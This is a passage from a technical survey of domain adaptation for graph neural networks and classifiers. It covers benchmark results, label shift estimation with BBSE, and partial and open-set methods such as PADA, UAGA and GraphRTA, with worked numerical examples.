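On the airport networks, SimGDA+ beat every specialised method in five of the six tasks. The exception was Europe to Brazil, where GRADE scored 75.83 and SimGDA+ 72.14. The Brazil network has only 131 airports, so the difference is about five airports. On the citation networks, A2GNN came first in four tasks and SimGDA+ in the other two.

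These results suggest that much of the complexity in specialised methods adds little to a well-chosen GNN with standard alignment. A2GNN, the most successful specialised design on citation networks, makes only a small change to how far information travels through the graph. The comparison favours SimGDA+, though, because SimGDA+ covers 42 combinations and nobody can tell which will score best without target labels, so its results are better evidence of what simple components can achieve than of what a practitioner should expect from them.

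The best amount of propagation also varied between networks. Ignoring neighbours hurt performance on most tasks in the citation, airport and blog networks, but generally helped on friendship networks from the streaming site Twitch and on the national citation networks, where class proportions shift heavily. Aggregating over several steps helped on citation networks but hurt on airport and blog networks. Aggregators with more trainable parameters generally did not help, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a bias towards the source domain.

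The benchmark paper concludes that methods designed for structure shift become important when shifts are large, but its full results are less favourable to these methods. On the national citation networks, which have the largest average structure and label shifts, Pair-Align beats UDAGCN on all three tasks in the main comparison, but UDAGCN scores higher on 23 of the full set of 30 country pairs. A structure shift alone is therefore not enough reason to choose a method designed for it, because the estimated weights can do more harm than the shift.

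Another experiment shows that feature distance is a weak guide to accuracy. It used arXiv papers up to 2016 as the source and papers from 2018 to 2020 as the target. Replacing the original features with averaged word vectors from text enriched by a language model raised A2GNN's accuracy from 58.89% to 65.35%, although the MMD between the periods rose slightly, from 0.0528 to 0.0535. The same change lowered UDAGCN's accuracy from 48.41% to 39.56%. The enriched text included the language model's guess at each paper's subject, so better adaptation doesn't fully explain A2GNN's gain.

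### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent methods report higher averages on the citation networks, but scores for the same older methods differ between papers. The Micro-F1 scores below for Citation to ACM come from GDABench and two 2026 papers. *Selectivity Matters* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2026) takes its baseline scores from earlier publications, while Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 baselines themselves. TDSS is a 2025 method that smooths predictions across target neighbourhoods.

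| Method | GDABench | Han and colleagues | Liu, Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN without adaptation | – | 70.58 | 66.59 |
| UDAGCN | 70.24 | 66.80 | 72.90 |
| Pair-Align | 58.06 | 65.85 | 55.42 |
| A2GNN | 76.15 | 74.63 | 75.68 |
| TDSS | – | 76.94 | 74.59 |
| The paper's own method | 73.18 | 77.05 | 76.06 |

UDAGCN is nearly four points worse than an unadapted GCN in one column and more than six points better in another. A2GNN is more consistent, and the best score from a newer method is less than one point above its GDABench result. On this task, who runs the experiment has affected scores more than two years of new methods have.

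SNIP, a method by Han and colleagues, removes source nodes whose position in the graph would be unusual in the target graph. It calculates four measures of centrality for each source node, such as its degree and how often it lies on shortest paths, and compares them with the target's averages. It then removes the 10% to 25% of source nodes that differ most. This is a crude form of importance weighting, in which every weight is 0 or 1. One weakness is that, in a citation graph, SNIP can remove a heavily cited source paper because it is far from the target's average, even if the target also has heavily cited papers.

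Combining SNIP with A2GNN raised the average over six citation tasks from 77.95 to 79.27, slightly below TDSS at 79.54. The pruning share and the importance of each centrality measure were additional settings to tune, so some of the gain may come from tuning them.

For EviGDA, Liu, Xu and colleagues trained an A2GNN-style model and, separately, a small graph-free network that uses only the node features and source labels. The final prediction is a weighted average of the two models' probabilities. Adding the graph-free network raised Macro-F1 by 8.21 points on airports and 10.59 on blogs, but by only 0.05 on citation networks. Replacing it with a second GNN did not bring similar gains, so the benefit did not come only from averaging two models. On airports, this network is not entirely graph-free, because the node features encode each airport's degree.

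EviGDA averages 78.4 Macro-F1 on the six citation tasks, compared with 75.6 for the paper's own run of A2GNN. In the paper's controls, the graph-free network and a new way of sampling target nodes for alignment account for only about 0.4 points of that difference. The rest probably comes from tuning and implementation. The paper also reports each score at the training epoch with the best Macro-F1, which nobody could identify without target labels.

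In the same rerun, how much a method helped depended on the graph. DFT, from *Enhancing Node-Level Graph Domain Adaptation by Alleviating Local Dependency*, was the best of the 13 baselines on both blog tasks, but on Citation to ACM it scored 68.35, less than two points above the unadapted GCN.

Liu, Xu and colleagues also tested the effect of neighbourhoods directly by rewiring the target's edges in four tasks, keeping every node's degree and features unchanged. At the highest level of rewiring, the graph model's Macro-F1 fell by 27 points on average, while the graph-free model's predictions stayed the same. The drop in the graph model's score closely tracked the loss of same-class neighbours.

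A graph-free model is therefore worth training before choosing a more elaborate method. It added only about 2% to training time in the paper's test, and comparing its predictions with the GNN's needs no target labels. Where the two models disagree, the edges are changing the answer, so those nodes are good candidates for a person to check, although the disagreement doesn't show which model is right.

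## When class proportions differ or source classes are missing from the target

If security papers make up 12% of the source, they might make up 12%, 6%, 1% or none of the target. The importance weight for the class is its target share divided by its source share, which is 1, 0.5, 0.08 or 0 in these four cases. A missing class is therefore an extreme case of a change in class proportions. Ren, Guo and Yan (2026) treat it this way in *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift*, as the name "extreme label shift" suggests.

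### Why matching features forces errors

Suppose half the source examples are positive, and a method has matched the distribution of target features exactly to that of the source. The classifier uses only these features, so it predicts "positive" equally often in both domains. If it is perfect on the source, it calls half the target examples positive. If only 20% of them are positive, at least 30% of its target predictions are false positives.

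Accepting a less accurate source classifier doesn't solve the problem. If the classifier labels a share r of each domain positive, its source error is at least |r − 0.5| and its target error at least |r − 0.2|, so the two errors total at least 0.3 for any r. With more than two classes, the minimum total error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two domains' class shares.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a lower bound for two-class problems that also covers imperfect matching:

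ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

Here d_Y is the distance between the class proportions of the two domains, and d_Z is the distance between their feature distributions. The bound applies when d_Y is at least as large as d_Z. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for ones that do not overlap. In the example d_Y is about 0.27, so with perfect matching the bound is only 3.7%, far below the 30% found by counting predictions. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest. But it shows that the conflict remains when matching is incomplete, because a classifier that is accurate in both domains needs features that differ about as much as the class proportions do. The bound also holds when the source and target have separate feature extractors, so A2GNN's unequal propagation doesn't avoid the problem.

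The same paper reports results for DANN trained on three collections of digit images with different class proportions. In all four adaptation tasks, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving. This fits the theory, although matching some digits to the wrong classes could cause a similar decline.

One solution is to weight the source classes before matching. If positives get a weight of 0.4 and negatives 1.6, the weighted source is 20% positive, and a perfect match no longer forces any errors. Importance-weighted DANN, from *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), uses this approach. It relies on *generalised label shift*, which *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (2025) defines to mean that some features have the same distribution within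 each class in both domains. The raw inputs of a class may still differ between domains.

Different class proportions do little harm if the classifier is accurate on every class. An upper bound by Ren and colleagues makes this precise. When both domains have the same classes, and the classifier treats each class alike in both, the difference between source and target error is at most

Σ |pₛ(y) − pₜ(y)| · (highest source error rate of any class)

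In the example the sum is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. If the classifier gets at most 5% of either class wrong, the target error is at most 3 percentage points above the source error.

### Estimating the target's class proportions

The weights depend on the target's class proportions, which have not been observed. Counting the model's predictions gives a poor estimate of them because the count includes the model's mistakes. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, correct the count using error rates measured on the source. They call the method *black-box shift estimation* (BBSE) because it needs only the classifier's outputs.

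Suppose that on source examples kept out of training, a classifier predicts "positive" for 90% of the positives and 20% of the negatives. If the true positive share of the target is q, the share of positive predictions there should be

0.9q + 0.2(1 − q)

If the classifier labels 34% of the target positive, then q = (0.34 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.2. The true share is 20%, 14 points below the raw figure. The classifier can be biased or fairly inaccurate, as long as its error rates are the same on the target. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in 1966 to compare a screening test with a reference test.

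With more classes, the same reasoning gives one equation per class. The coefficients come from the *confusion matrix*, which records how often each combination of predicted and true class occurs in the source. If half the source is positive, the matrix for this example is:

| | Truly positive | Truly negative |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted positive | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Predicted negative | 0.05 | 0.40 |

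The class weights w₊ and w₋ must reproduce the target predictions:

0.45w₊ + 0.10w₋ = 0.34

0.05w₊ + 0.40w₋ = 0.66

The solution is w₊ = 0.4 and w₋ = 1.6, the weights used above.

One can then retrain the classifier with each source example weighted by its class, or keep the model and adjust its probabilities. If it gives an input a 60% chance of being positive, the adjusted probability is

(0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1.6) = 27%

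and the prediction changes to "negative". This adjustment is correct under label shift if the original probability was accurate for the source.

Under BBSE's assumptions, the class proportions have changed exactly when the distribution of predicted classes has, so one can test for a shift by comparing the classifier's predictions on held-out source examples with those on the target. If shifts are rare, Lipton and colleagues recommend correcting the classifier only after a test detects one, because an unnecessary correction can make it worse.

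### When the estimate fails

BBSE works only if each class looks the same in both domains, every target class appears in the source, and the confusion matrix is invertible, which means the equations have exactly one solution.

The first condition is the label shift assumption, and even small violations can noticeably bias the estimate. Suppose negatives look slightly different in the target, and the classifier now mistakes 30% of them for positives instead of 20%. If the true share of positives is 20%, the classifier would label 42% of the target positive, and BBSE would estimate a share of 31%.

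Lipton and colleagues suggest checking the label shift assumption by weighting the source examples by the estimated class weights and comparing their features with the target's, for example with the kernel distance used in feature matching. Under label shift, any remaining difference should be small enough for sampling error to explain. The comparison has to use more than the predicted classes, because BBSE sets the weights to make those agree. If 10% of the weighted source titles contain "ledger" but 70% of target titles do, label shift alone cannot explain the difference.

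The check can pass even when the assumption is false. In the earlier example of the library with concept shift, the features would match perfectly, but BBSE would estimate that 50% of target papers are about databases when the true share is 30%.

The third condition concerns stability. In a two-class problem, any error in the predicted share gets divided by the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates. The table assumes a true share of 20% and counts only the chance variation in a sample of 1,000 target examples:

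| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Effect of a 1-point error in the predicted share | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.4 points | 2 points |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 3.3 points | 5 points |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 10 points | 16 points |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | No estimate possible | – |

With many classes, the corresponding quantity is σ, the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix. It is zero if the classifier cannot distinguish some of the classes. The bound on the squared error of the weights is proportional to 1/σ² and shrinks as the source and target samples grow. Even with a perfect classifier, σ is only as large as the share of the rarest source class. It would be 0.2 for five equally common topics but only 0.06 for DBLP, which makes the bound about 11 times larger.

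Computing σ requires only source labels, so σ can guide the choice of classifier. If σ is too small, the published algorithm leaves all weights at 1. If the classifier never predicts a rare class, using its predicted probabilities instead of its predicted labels may make the matrix invertible. Merging classes that the classifier confuses can also make the estimates for the other classes usable, but the merged classes no longer have separate estimates. BBSE can also produce negative weights for classes that are rare in the target. Lipton and colleagues set these to zero, but a large negative weight may mean that an assumption is wrong.

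### Partial domain adaptation

Partial domain adaptation is difficult when we don't know which source classes the target lacks. If we do know, we can remove them. For example, someone adapting an age model from UTKFace to AFAD can drop every source photograph outside AFAD's age range, so that both datasets have the same label set.

Matching all the source features to the target is then especially risky. If the source has five equally common topics, the target lacks security papers, and the features match exactly, a perfect source classifier will wrongly assign 20% of target papers to security. If a model trained on the source alone would have made fewer errors, the adaptation has caused *negative transfer*.

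Cao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Partial Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, proposed a method called PADA that reduces the influence of classes the target seems to lack. It averages the classifier's predicted probabilities over all target inputs and divides the results by the largest:

| | Databases | AI | Vision | Networking | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted probability | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
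| Class weight | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

Averaging reduces the effect of occasional mistakes. PADA then multiplies each source example's classification loss and domain-discriminator loss by the weight of its class. Security papers therefore have little effect on the classifier, and training does little to make the features of target papers resemble theirs. PADA updates the weights as training continues.

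The original experiments used all the source classes but only some of them in the target: 10 of 31 for Office-31, 25 of 65 for Office-Home, and 84 of 1,000 for ImageNet to Caltech. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over six tasks for Office-31 and twelve for Office-Home. Its first row shows the highest accuracy possible with exact matching and a perfect source classifier, assuming all classes in a domain are equally common.

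| | Office-31 | Office-Home | ImageNet to Caltech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit under exact matching | 32 | 38 | 8 |
| No adaptation | 75.6 | 53.7 | 71.7 |
| DANN | 42.4 | 47.4 | 68.7 |
| PADA | 92.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| PADA without discriminator weights | 85.4 | 52.1 | – |
| PADA without classifier weights | 90.9 | 55.6 | – |

On Office-31, DANN scored 33 points lower than no adaptation, not far above the limit. On ImageNet to Caltech it scored only 3 points lower, so it must have been far from an exact match. The limit applies only when the match is exact, so it doesn't predict what DANN will score. Negative transfer isn't inevitable, since DANN raised average accuracy from 54.8% to 62.4% on VisDA, which pairs computer-generated images with real ones, even though half the source classes were missing from the target.

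Removing the discriminator weights from PADA hurt performance more than removing the classifier weights, which supports the explanation that matching is the main cause of the damage. DANN's performance fell quickly as Cao and colleagues reduced the number of target classes. With all 31 classes present, PADA performed about as well as DANN, so the weights did no visible harm when they weren't needed.

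PADA's weights can be unreliable when target classes differ in size. An average predicted probability of 0.04 for security could mean that the target has no security papers and the classifier makes a few mistakes, or that the target has a few security papers. *Associative Partial Domain Adaptation* (2020) identifies this averaging as the reason such methods cannot handle imbalanced targets. BBSE could correct for the expected mistakes, but only if the classifier's source error rates also apply to the target.

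*Unveiling Class-Labeling Structure for Universal Domain Adaptation* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the *prediction margin*, the highest class probability minus the second highest, averaged over the target inputs assigned to each class. If the few papers labelled "security" typically get probabilities of 0.35 for security and 0.30 for networking, the class gets a weight of 0.05 before normalisation. A rare class that the model recognises confidently can still get a high weight.

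All these weights depend on predictions that the domain shift may have distorted. Ren and colleagues argue that learning good weights generally requires a negligible difference between the domains. They add that images of one shared class can differ more across domains than a shared class differs from a private one, so a single distance threshold may discard the wrong examples. Their method, ReOT, uses *optimal transport*, which finds the way to move one set of points onto another with the least total movement. ReOT allows movement only between examples with the same actual or predicted label, and uses the amount moved to or from each example to judge whether it belongs to a private class.

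On the partial version of Office-Home, ReOT's classification loss alone gave 61.4% accuracy, and the full method gave 78.7%. The corresponding figures for Office-31 were 87.1% and 98.4%. These comparisons are more informative than comparing ReOT with PADA, because the ReOT and PADA papers trained their networks differently.

Published scores for partial adaptation also depend on how researchers select a model. *A Reproducible and Realistic Evaluation of Partial Domain Adaptation Methods* (2022) compared seven methods under seven selection strategies. In most cases, selection without target labels gave significantly lower accuracy than selection with a small labelled target set. The paper concludes that nobody can confidently deploy a partial adaptation model selected without target labels.

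### RLSbench

Most adaptation benchmarks have similar class proportions in source and target, so they are of little use for studying these problems. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) varied the proportions deliberately in *RLSbench*. They took 56 source-target pairs from 14 datasets of images, text and tables. They left the source proportions unchanged, and for each target they either kept the original proportions or drew new ones at four levels of severity, with two random draws per level. They tested 13 adaptation methods on the resulting 560 pairs. They call the setting *relaxed label shift* because the inputs within each class also change somewhat between domains.

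When class proportions changed little or not at all, adaptation often beat ordinary training on source data. Under the most severe change, every method tested on images except Noisy Student, a form of self-training, performed worse on average than a model without adaptation. These weaker methods included other forms of self-training, test-time methods and adversarial matching.

Garg and colleagues then added two corrections that work with almost any method:

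1. *Resampling* balances the classes during training, using true labels for the source and pseudo-labels for the target.
2. *Reweighting* estimates the target's class proportions after training, with a regularised version of BBSE, and adjusts the classifier's probabilities.

Under large changes in proportions, the corrections often added 2 to 10 points of accuracy. Without such changes, they made less than half a point of difference. The average gains over all severity levels are smaller. FixMatch, a self-training method that requires consistent predictions on altered copies of an image, had the highest average on images:

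| Method | Images, no correction | Images, both corrections | Satellite images, no correction | Satellite images, both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 68.9 | 69.0 | 69.0 | 70.3 |
| DANN | 70.9 | 71.8 | 60.1 | 54.5 |
| Conditional DANN | 71.4 | 72.3 | 60.8 | 55.2 |
| FixMatch | 73.4 | 74.1 | 68.4 | 66.7 |

The unadapted model uses reweighting only. Existing methods with both corrections often beat methods designed specifically for this setting, such as importance-weighted DANN.

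The satellite results contradict the paper's statement that the corrections seem to help on all the image datasets. Reweighting alone raised DANN's accuracy from 60.1% to 61.6%, but resampling alone lowered it to 56.4%, probably because resampling relies on pseudo-labels and about two in five of DANN's predictions on these images were wrong. Reweighting an unadapted model is a safer first step, and it can be enough. On comments labelled for toxicity, the benchmark's only text dataset, it raised accuracy from 86.8% to 89.1%, compared with 89.3% for the best adapted model.

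### Correcting class proportions on graphs

Graph methods can use the same class weights in the loss on source nodes, as Pair-Align does alongside its edge weights. Estimating the class weights is harder on graphs, because a change in class proportions also changes the neighbourhoods. Suppose half of each paper's links go to papers on its own topic and the other half to papers chosen at random. If database papers make up 50% of the source and 20% of the target, a paper on another topic has on average 25% database neighbours in the source but only 10% in the target. This changes the paper's GNN representation but not its title, so the label shift assumption fails for the representation.

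In this example, BBSE with a GNN would tend to underestimate the share of database papers. Both kinds of paper now have fewer database neighbours, so the GNN predicts "databases" less often for each kind than its error rates on the source data imply. A classifier that uses only titles avoids this problem, and its lower accuracy matters less because BBSE corrects for known errors. Using the title classifier to estimate the proportions is therefore sensible even if a GNN makes the final predictions.

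There is little evidence so far that correcting class proportions on graphs works reliably. Pair-Align often lost to UDAGCN on the national citation networks, where those proportions differ most. On one of the two blog tasks in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, Pair-Align averaged 32.2% with a standard deviation of 10.9 points across runs, while the much simpler SimGDA had a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The benchmark does not isolate the cause, but unstable weight estimates may be responsible. Comparing the estimated class shares across several training runs would help check this.

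## When the target contains classes the source lacks

A class's importance weight is its share of the target divided by its share of the source. The weight is zero for a class missing from the target, but undefined for a class missing from the source, which also has no source examples to reweight. Reweighting therefore can't help when the target, DBLP, contains robotics papers and the source, ACM, has none. Open-set and universal adaptation instead aim to mark the robotics papers "unknown" and label the rest correctly.

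### Why full alignment hides new classes

Suppose ACM has five equally common topics, while in DBLP each of these topics accounts for 16% of papers and robotics, which ACM lacks, accounts for the other 20%. A method that makes the two feature distributions identical has to place 20% of DBLP papers in each region that an ACM topic occupies. One way to do this is to spread the robotics papers evenly over the five regions, adding 4 percentage points to each. The classifier then assigns them ACM topics with the same confidence as for any other paper in those regions.

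Adding an "unknown" output doesn't solve the problem once the source and target feature distributions match exactly. As with other differences in class proportions, the classifier then has to use each output equally often in both domains, so its source and target error rates still add up to at least 20%.

### The open-set bound

Call the source classes 1 to K and the unknown class K + 1, and let π be the share of target inputs in the unknown class. The target error is then a weighted average of the error on known classes and the error on the unknown class:

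ε_T(h) = (1 − π) · ε_known(h) + π · ε_unknown(h)

The usual bound of source error, distance and joint error still applies to the known classes. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Open Set Domain Adaptation*, used this idea to bound the total. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Set Cross-Network Node Classification via Unknown-Excluded Adversarial Graph Domain Alignment*, give the result as

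ε_T(h) / (1 − π) ≤ ε_S(h) + D + (π / (1 − π)) · ε_unknown(h) + Λ

D is the distance between the source inputs and the target inputs from known classes only. Λ is the error of the best joint classifier and corresponds to λ in the closed-set bound. Suppose π is 20%, the source error is 5%, D is 10%, Λ is 2%, and the classifier misses half of the unknown inputs. The right-hand side is then 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.02 = 0.295, so the target error is at most 0.8 × 0.295, or 23.6%.

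Under the formula, a method must classify the source well, align it with only the known part of the target, and recognise the unknown part. This is difficult because both D and ε_unknown depend on which target inputs are unknown.

Li, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation*, give the bound in another form, which replaces the unknown-class term with the *open-set difference*:

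Δ = u_T / (1 − π) − u_S

Here u_T and u_S are the shares of target and source inputs that the classifier does *not* mark "unknown", and measuring them requires no labels. Suppose the classifier in the example also marks 5% of known-class inputs "unknown" in both domains. Then u_T is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86, u_S is 0.95, and Δ is 0.86/0.8 − 0.95 = 0.125, which equals the term it replaces, 0.25 × 0.5. Δ and that term can differ by up to D if the classifier treats known classes differently in the two domains, so this version of the bound counts D twice.

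π still has to be estimated, and a low Δ can be misleading. A flexible network could learn to recognise the domain and label every target input "unknown" but no source input. Δ would then be −1, even though the network would misclassify every target input from a known class. This problem matters for *Bridging the Theoretical Bound and Deep Algorithms for Open Set Domain Adaptation* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2020), which extends the bound from shallow classifiers to deep networks.

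### Separating, then aligning

Most open-set methods follow some version of this procedure:

1. **Score each target input** for how likely it is to belong to a known class. Lifshitz and Wolf add the highest class probability to the domain classifier's probability that the input comes from the source. A DBLP paper with values of 0.9 and 0.6 scores 1.5, while a robotics paper with 0.4 and 0.3 scores 0.7.
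2. **Split the target** into likely known and likely unknown inputs. Lifshitz and Wolf use a final threshold of 1.0. For choosing pseudo-labels, they start at 1.5 and lower the threshold as training continues, because early scores are less reliable.
3. **Align only the likely known inputs** with the source, for example by giving the others little or no weight in the domain discriminator's loss.
4. **Add an output for the unknown class** and train it on the likely unknown inputs. Some methods skip this step and keep using the threshold.
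5. **Repeat**, since better features should give better scores.

An imperfect split can still be useful. Suppose 200 of 1,000 target papers are about robotics, and the split catches 150 of them but also sets aside 80 known-topic papers. The alignment then uses 720 known-topic papers and 50 robotics papers, so the share of robotics falls from 20% to 6.5%. A poor split does harm, because aligning robotics papers with the source makes them harder to detect in the next round.

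### Thresholds, mixture models and learned rejection

A fixed threshold is the simplest way to split the target, but a value that works well on one dataset can work badly on another. Li and colleagues searched for the best threshold on each of six image datasets and found values ranging from −0.5 to 0.5 on the same confidence scale. Mussard, Pacheco and colleagues (2025) likewise find in *Deep Joint Distribution Optimal Transport for Universal Domain Adaptation on Time Series* that the best threshold often varies between datasets and tasks. They also point out that neural networks can be overconfident about unknown inputs.

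Their own method lowers the model's confidence in inputs that lie far from the source examples. It then chooses a new threshold for each batch, using image-processing algorithms that find the best division between low and high values. This assumes that every batch contains both known and unknown inputs. If 3% of the target is unknown, a random batch of 32 has a 38% chance of containing no unknown inputs, but the algorithm will still divide it in two.

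A *mixture model* makes the split gradual. GraphRTA, a graph method described below, calculates the entropy of each target node's prediction and fits two overlapping Beta distributions to the results, one for known nodes and one for unknown nodes. Suppose the fit puts 70% of nodes in the known group, and an entropy of 0.8 has a density of 0.2 in that group and 2.0 in the unknown group. The probability that a node with this entropy is known is

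(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 2.0) = 19%

This avoids choosing a cut-off by hand, but it assumes that the examples form two groups and that the more uncertain group belongs to unknown classes. Predictions may be uncertain for a database paper with an odd title and confident for a robotics paper full of computer-vision terms.

*Learned rejection* trains the classifier itself to label inputs as unknown, but the source has no unknown examples to learn from. *Open Set Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2018) addresses this with adversarial training. The classifier learns to give every target input a 0.5 probability of being unknown, while the feature extractor learns to push that probability away from 0.5. The probability tends to move towards 0 for inputs that resemble the source and towards 1 for the others. *OVANet* instead trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each source class,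 with the other source classes as negative examples. It labels an input unknown if the classifier for the input's most likely class rejects it.

Some evidence supports learned rejection. In the VisDA results collected by Li and colleagues, OVANet recognises 41.0% of unknown images and correctly classifies 75.3% of known ones, compared with 20.4% and 60.8% for UAN, an early method that uses a threshold. However, the two methods also differ in other ways. *Towards Unsupervised Open-Set Graph Domain Adaptation via Dual Reprogramming* provides a more controlled comparison, in which GraphRTA did better than a version of itself with an entropy threshold.

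### The H-score

Ordinary accuracy can hide a complete failure to detect new classes. Suppose a model is right on 90% of known-class inputs and 5% of unknown ones, and 20% of the target is unknown. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 5 = 73%. The H-score, which later papers credit to Fu, Cao and colleagues, in *Learning to Detect Open Classes for Universal Domain Adaptation*, is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies:

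H = 2 · a_known · a_unknown / (a_known + a_unknown)

In this case the H-score is 2 × 90 × 5 / 95, or about 9.5%. The harmonic mean always lies between the smaller value and twice the smaller value, so a low H-score means at least one accuracy is low.

The H-score does not show whether accuracy is low on the known classes or on the unknown class. A model with accuracies of 90% and 35% gets about the same score as one with 50% on both. The score also gives the unknown class half the weight, whether it makes up 3% of the target or most of it. If the target has no unknown inputs, the score is undefined. It is therefore best to report both accuracies alongside it.

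### UAGA: pushing unknown papers away

UAGA is the method that Shen and colleagues designed with the open-set bound in mind. They tested it on a new set of citation networks, because the usual five topics leave few ways to divide known from unknown classes. The new networks have nine topics:

| Network | Years | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Citation-v1 | 1997–2003 | 9,737 |
| DBLP-v4 | 2004–2011 | 8,653 |
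| ACM-v8 | 2012–2015 | 8,806 |

In the main experiments, five topics are known and the other four form the unknown class.

Neighbours can help to identify unknown papers, because merging the unknown topics into one class never reduces the share of same-class neighbours. Suppose a robotics paper has three neighbours, one each on robotics, graphics and databases. Only one is on the same topic, but if robotics and graphics are both unknown, two are in the same class. UAGA's classifier therefore combines the outputs of neighbouring papers, including their "unknown" outputs.

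Training has two stages. In the *separation* stage, a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and a classifier with six outputs use the adversarial method of *Open Set Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*. This gives a rough boundary between known and unknown papers. The *adaptation* stage then repeats these steps:

1. Take the R target papers with the highest unknown probability as a provisional unknown group.
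2. Cluster the target papers into six groups. Five of the starting points are the average source features of the known topics, and the sixth is the average of the provisional unknown group.
3. Give a paper a pseudo-label if its cluster and the classifier's prediction agree. Papers in the provisional group that have no pseudo-label yet become "unknown".
4. Train on the pseudo-labels and align the domains with a discriminator, but reverse the usual treatment of pseudo-unknown papers.

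UAGA's main innovation is in step 4. For pseudo-unknown papers, it switches off the gradient reversal that adversarial alignment normally uses. The feature extractor then makes these papers easier to tell apart from the source, which pushes them away from the known topics.

The table gives results for Citation to DBLP in per cent. AUC measures how well a method ranks unknown papers above known ones, and random guessing scores 50. The accuracy on unknown papers is calculated from the published averages with and without the unknown class. The columns do not reproduce the H-score exactly because it uses individual papers, while the known-class figure is an average over topics.

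| Method | Known-class accuracy | Unknown-class accuracy | AUC | H-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDAGCN (closed-set adaptation) | 63.14 | 15 | 54.01 | 21.97 |
| OODGAT (detection without adaptation) | 27.02 | 84 | 70.36 | 51.73 |
| UDANE (earlier adaptation method without the closed-set assumption) | 61.78 | 34 | 55.90 | 43.85 |
| UAGA | 74.00 | 45 | 73.72 | 56.41 |
| UAGA without the push | 74.1 | 30 | 72.5 | 42.8 |

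UDAGCN classifies known topics fairly well but misses about 85% of unknown papers, as one would expect from aligning everything. Its H-score varied a good deal between runs, but two other closed-set methods also scored about 23. OODGAT finds most unknown papers but gets most known ones wrong. UAGA has the best balance, although it still assigns a known topic to more than half of the unknown papers.

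Removing the push hardly changes the accuracy on known topics, but it lowers the H-score by almost 14 points. The AUC falls by only about one point, so the model still ranks unknown papers almost as well but marks fewer of them "unknown". The same happened on Citation to ACM, where the H-score fell from 61.4 to 35.1 and the AUC from 83.4 to 80.9. A better threshold might therefore recover some of the lost H-score.

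Combining neighbours' outputs mattered far more on Citation to DBLP than on Citation to ACM. With a classifier that ignored neighbours, the H-score was 58.9 on the ACM task but only 0.03 on the DBLP task, where the model recognised almost no unknown papers.

Shen and colleagues' report that UAGA beats UDANE and another recent method by a large margin on all six tasks holds for known-class accuracy, but on three of the tasks UAGA's H-score is less than one point above UDANE's. UAGA also needs a value for R, which Shen and colleagues chose from 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000. These values equal 23% to 46% of the number of DBLP papers, so choosing R comes close to guessing the size of the unknown class. In another experiment with more unknown topics and fewer known ones, known-class accuracy generally rose and AUC fell.

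### GraphRTA: changing the model and the graph

GraphRTA uses the five-topic ACM, Citation and DBLP networks from the earlier sections, with three topics known and two unknown. It combines several ideas:

1. **Estimating who is unknown.** The Beta mixture gives each target paper a probability of being known.
2. **Three-way alignment.** The domain discriminator has three categories: source, target-known and target-unknown. A target paper with a 19% chance of being known counts as 19% target-known and 81% target-unknown.
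3. **An extra output.** The classifier learns from each source paper twice. It first learns the correct topic. The method then removes that topic from the outputs and trains the classifier to choose "unknown" from those that remain. "Unknown" thus becomes the second choice for every source paper, and should win when no known topic fits.
4. **Pruning the model.** GraphRTA sets to zero the weights with the smallest gradients, on the theory that they contribute little to generalisation and may encode quirks of the source.
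5. **Editing the target graph.** It learns small changes to the node features and adds or removes a limited number of edges, so that predictions become more confident and unknown papers stand apart.

On ACM to Citation, GraphRTA has an accuracy of 66.26% and an H-score of 66.33. OpenWGL, an older method for detecting new classes in graphs, has an accuracy of 49.98% but an H-score of 5.57. One of the two accuracies combined in OpenWGL's H-score must therefore be between about 2.8% and 5.6%. The paper attributes the low score to a failure to recognise papers from unknown classes.

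Closed-set methods do much better here than in the UAGA experiments. One of them, with a threshold added, reached an H-score of 64.21 on Citation to DBLP, compared with 65.99 for GraphRTA. On DBLP to ACM, an older open-set method scored higher than GraphRTA, with 60.54 against 59.41.

The paper also divides a large network of arXiv papers by date. It has 40 subjects, of which 30 are known. For a model trained on papers up to 2016 and tested on papers from 2018 to 2020, the accuracies are:

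| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Unadapted GNNs (three types) | 41.57 to 42.75 |
| Closed-set adaptation (five methods) | 27.71 to 39.28 |
| Open-set methods (six that ran) | 24.79 to 38.38 |
| GraphRTA | 45.52 |

Every unadapted GNN beat every method except GraphRTA. However, the two best H-scores on this task came from adaptation methods, GraphRTA (46.25) and a closed-set method (44.19). The unadapted networks were probably better at labelling known subjects and worse at spotting new ones. Which model is preferable depends on how important it is to spot new subjects.

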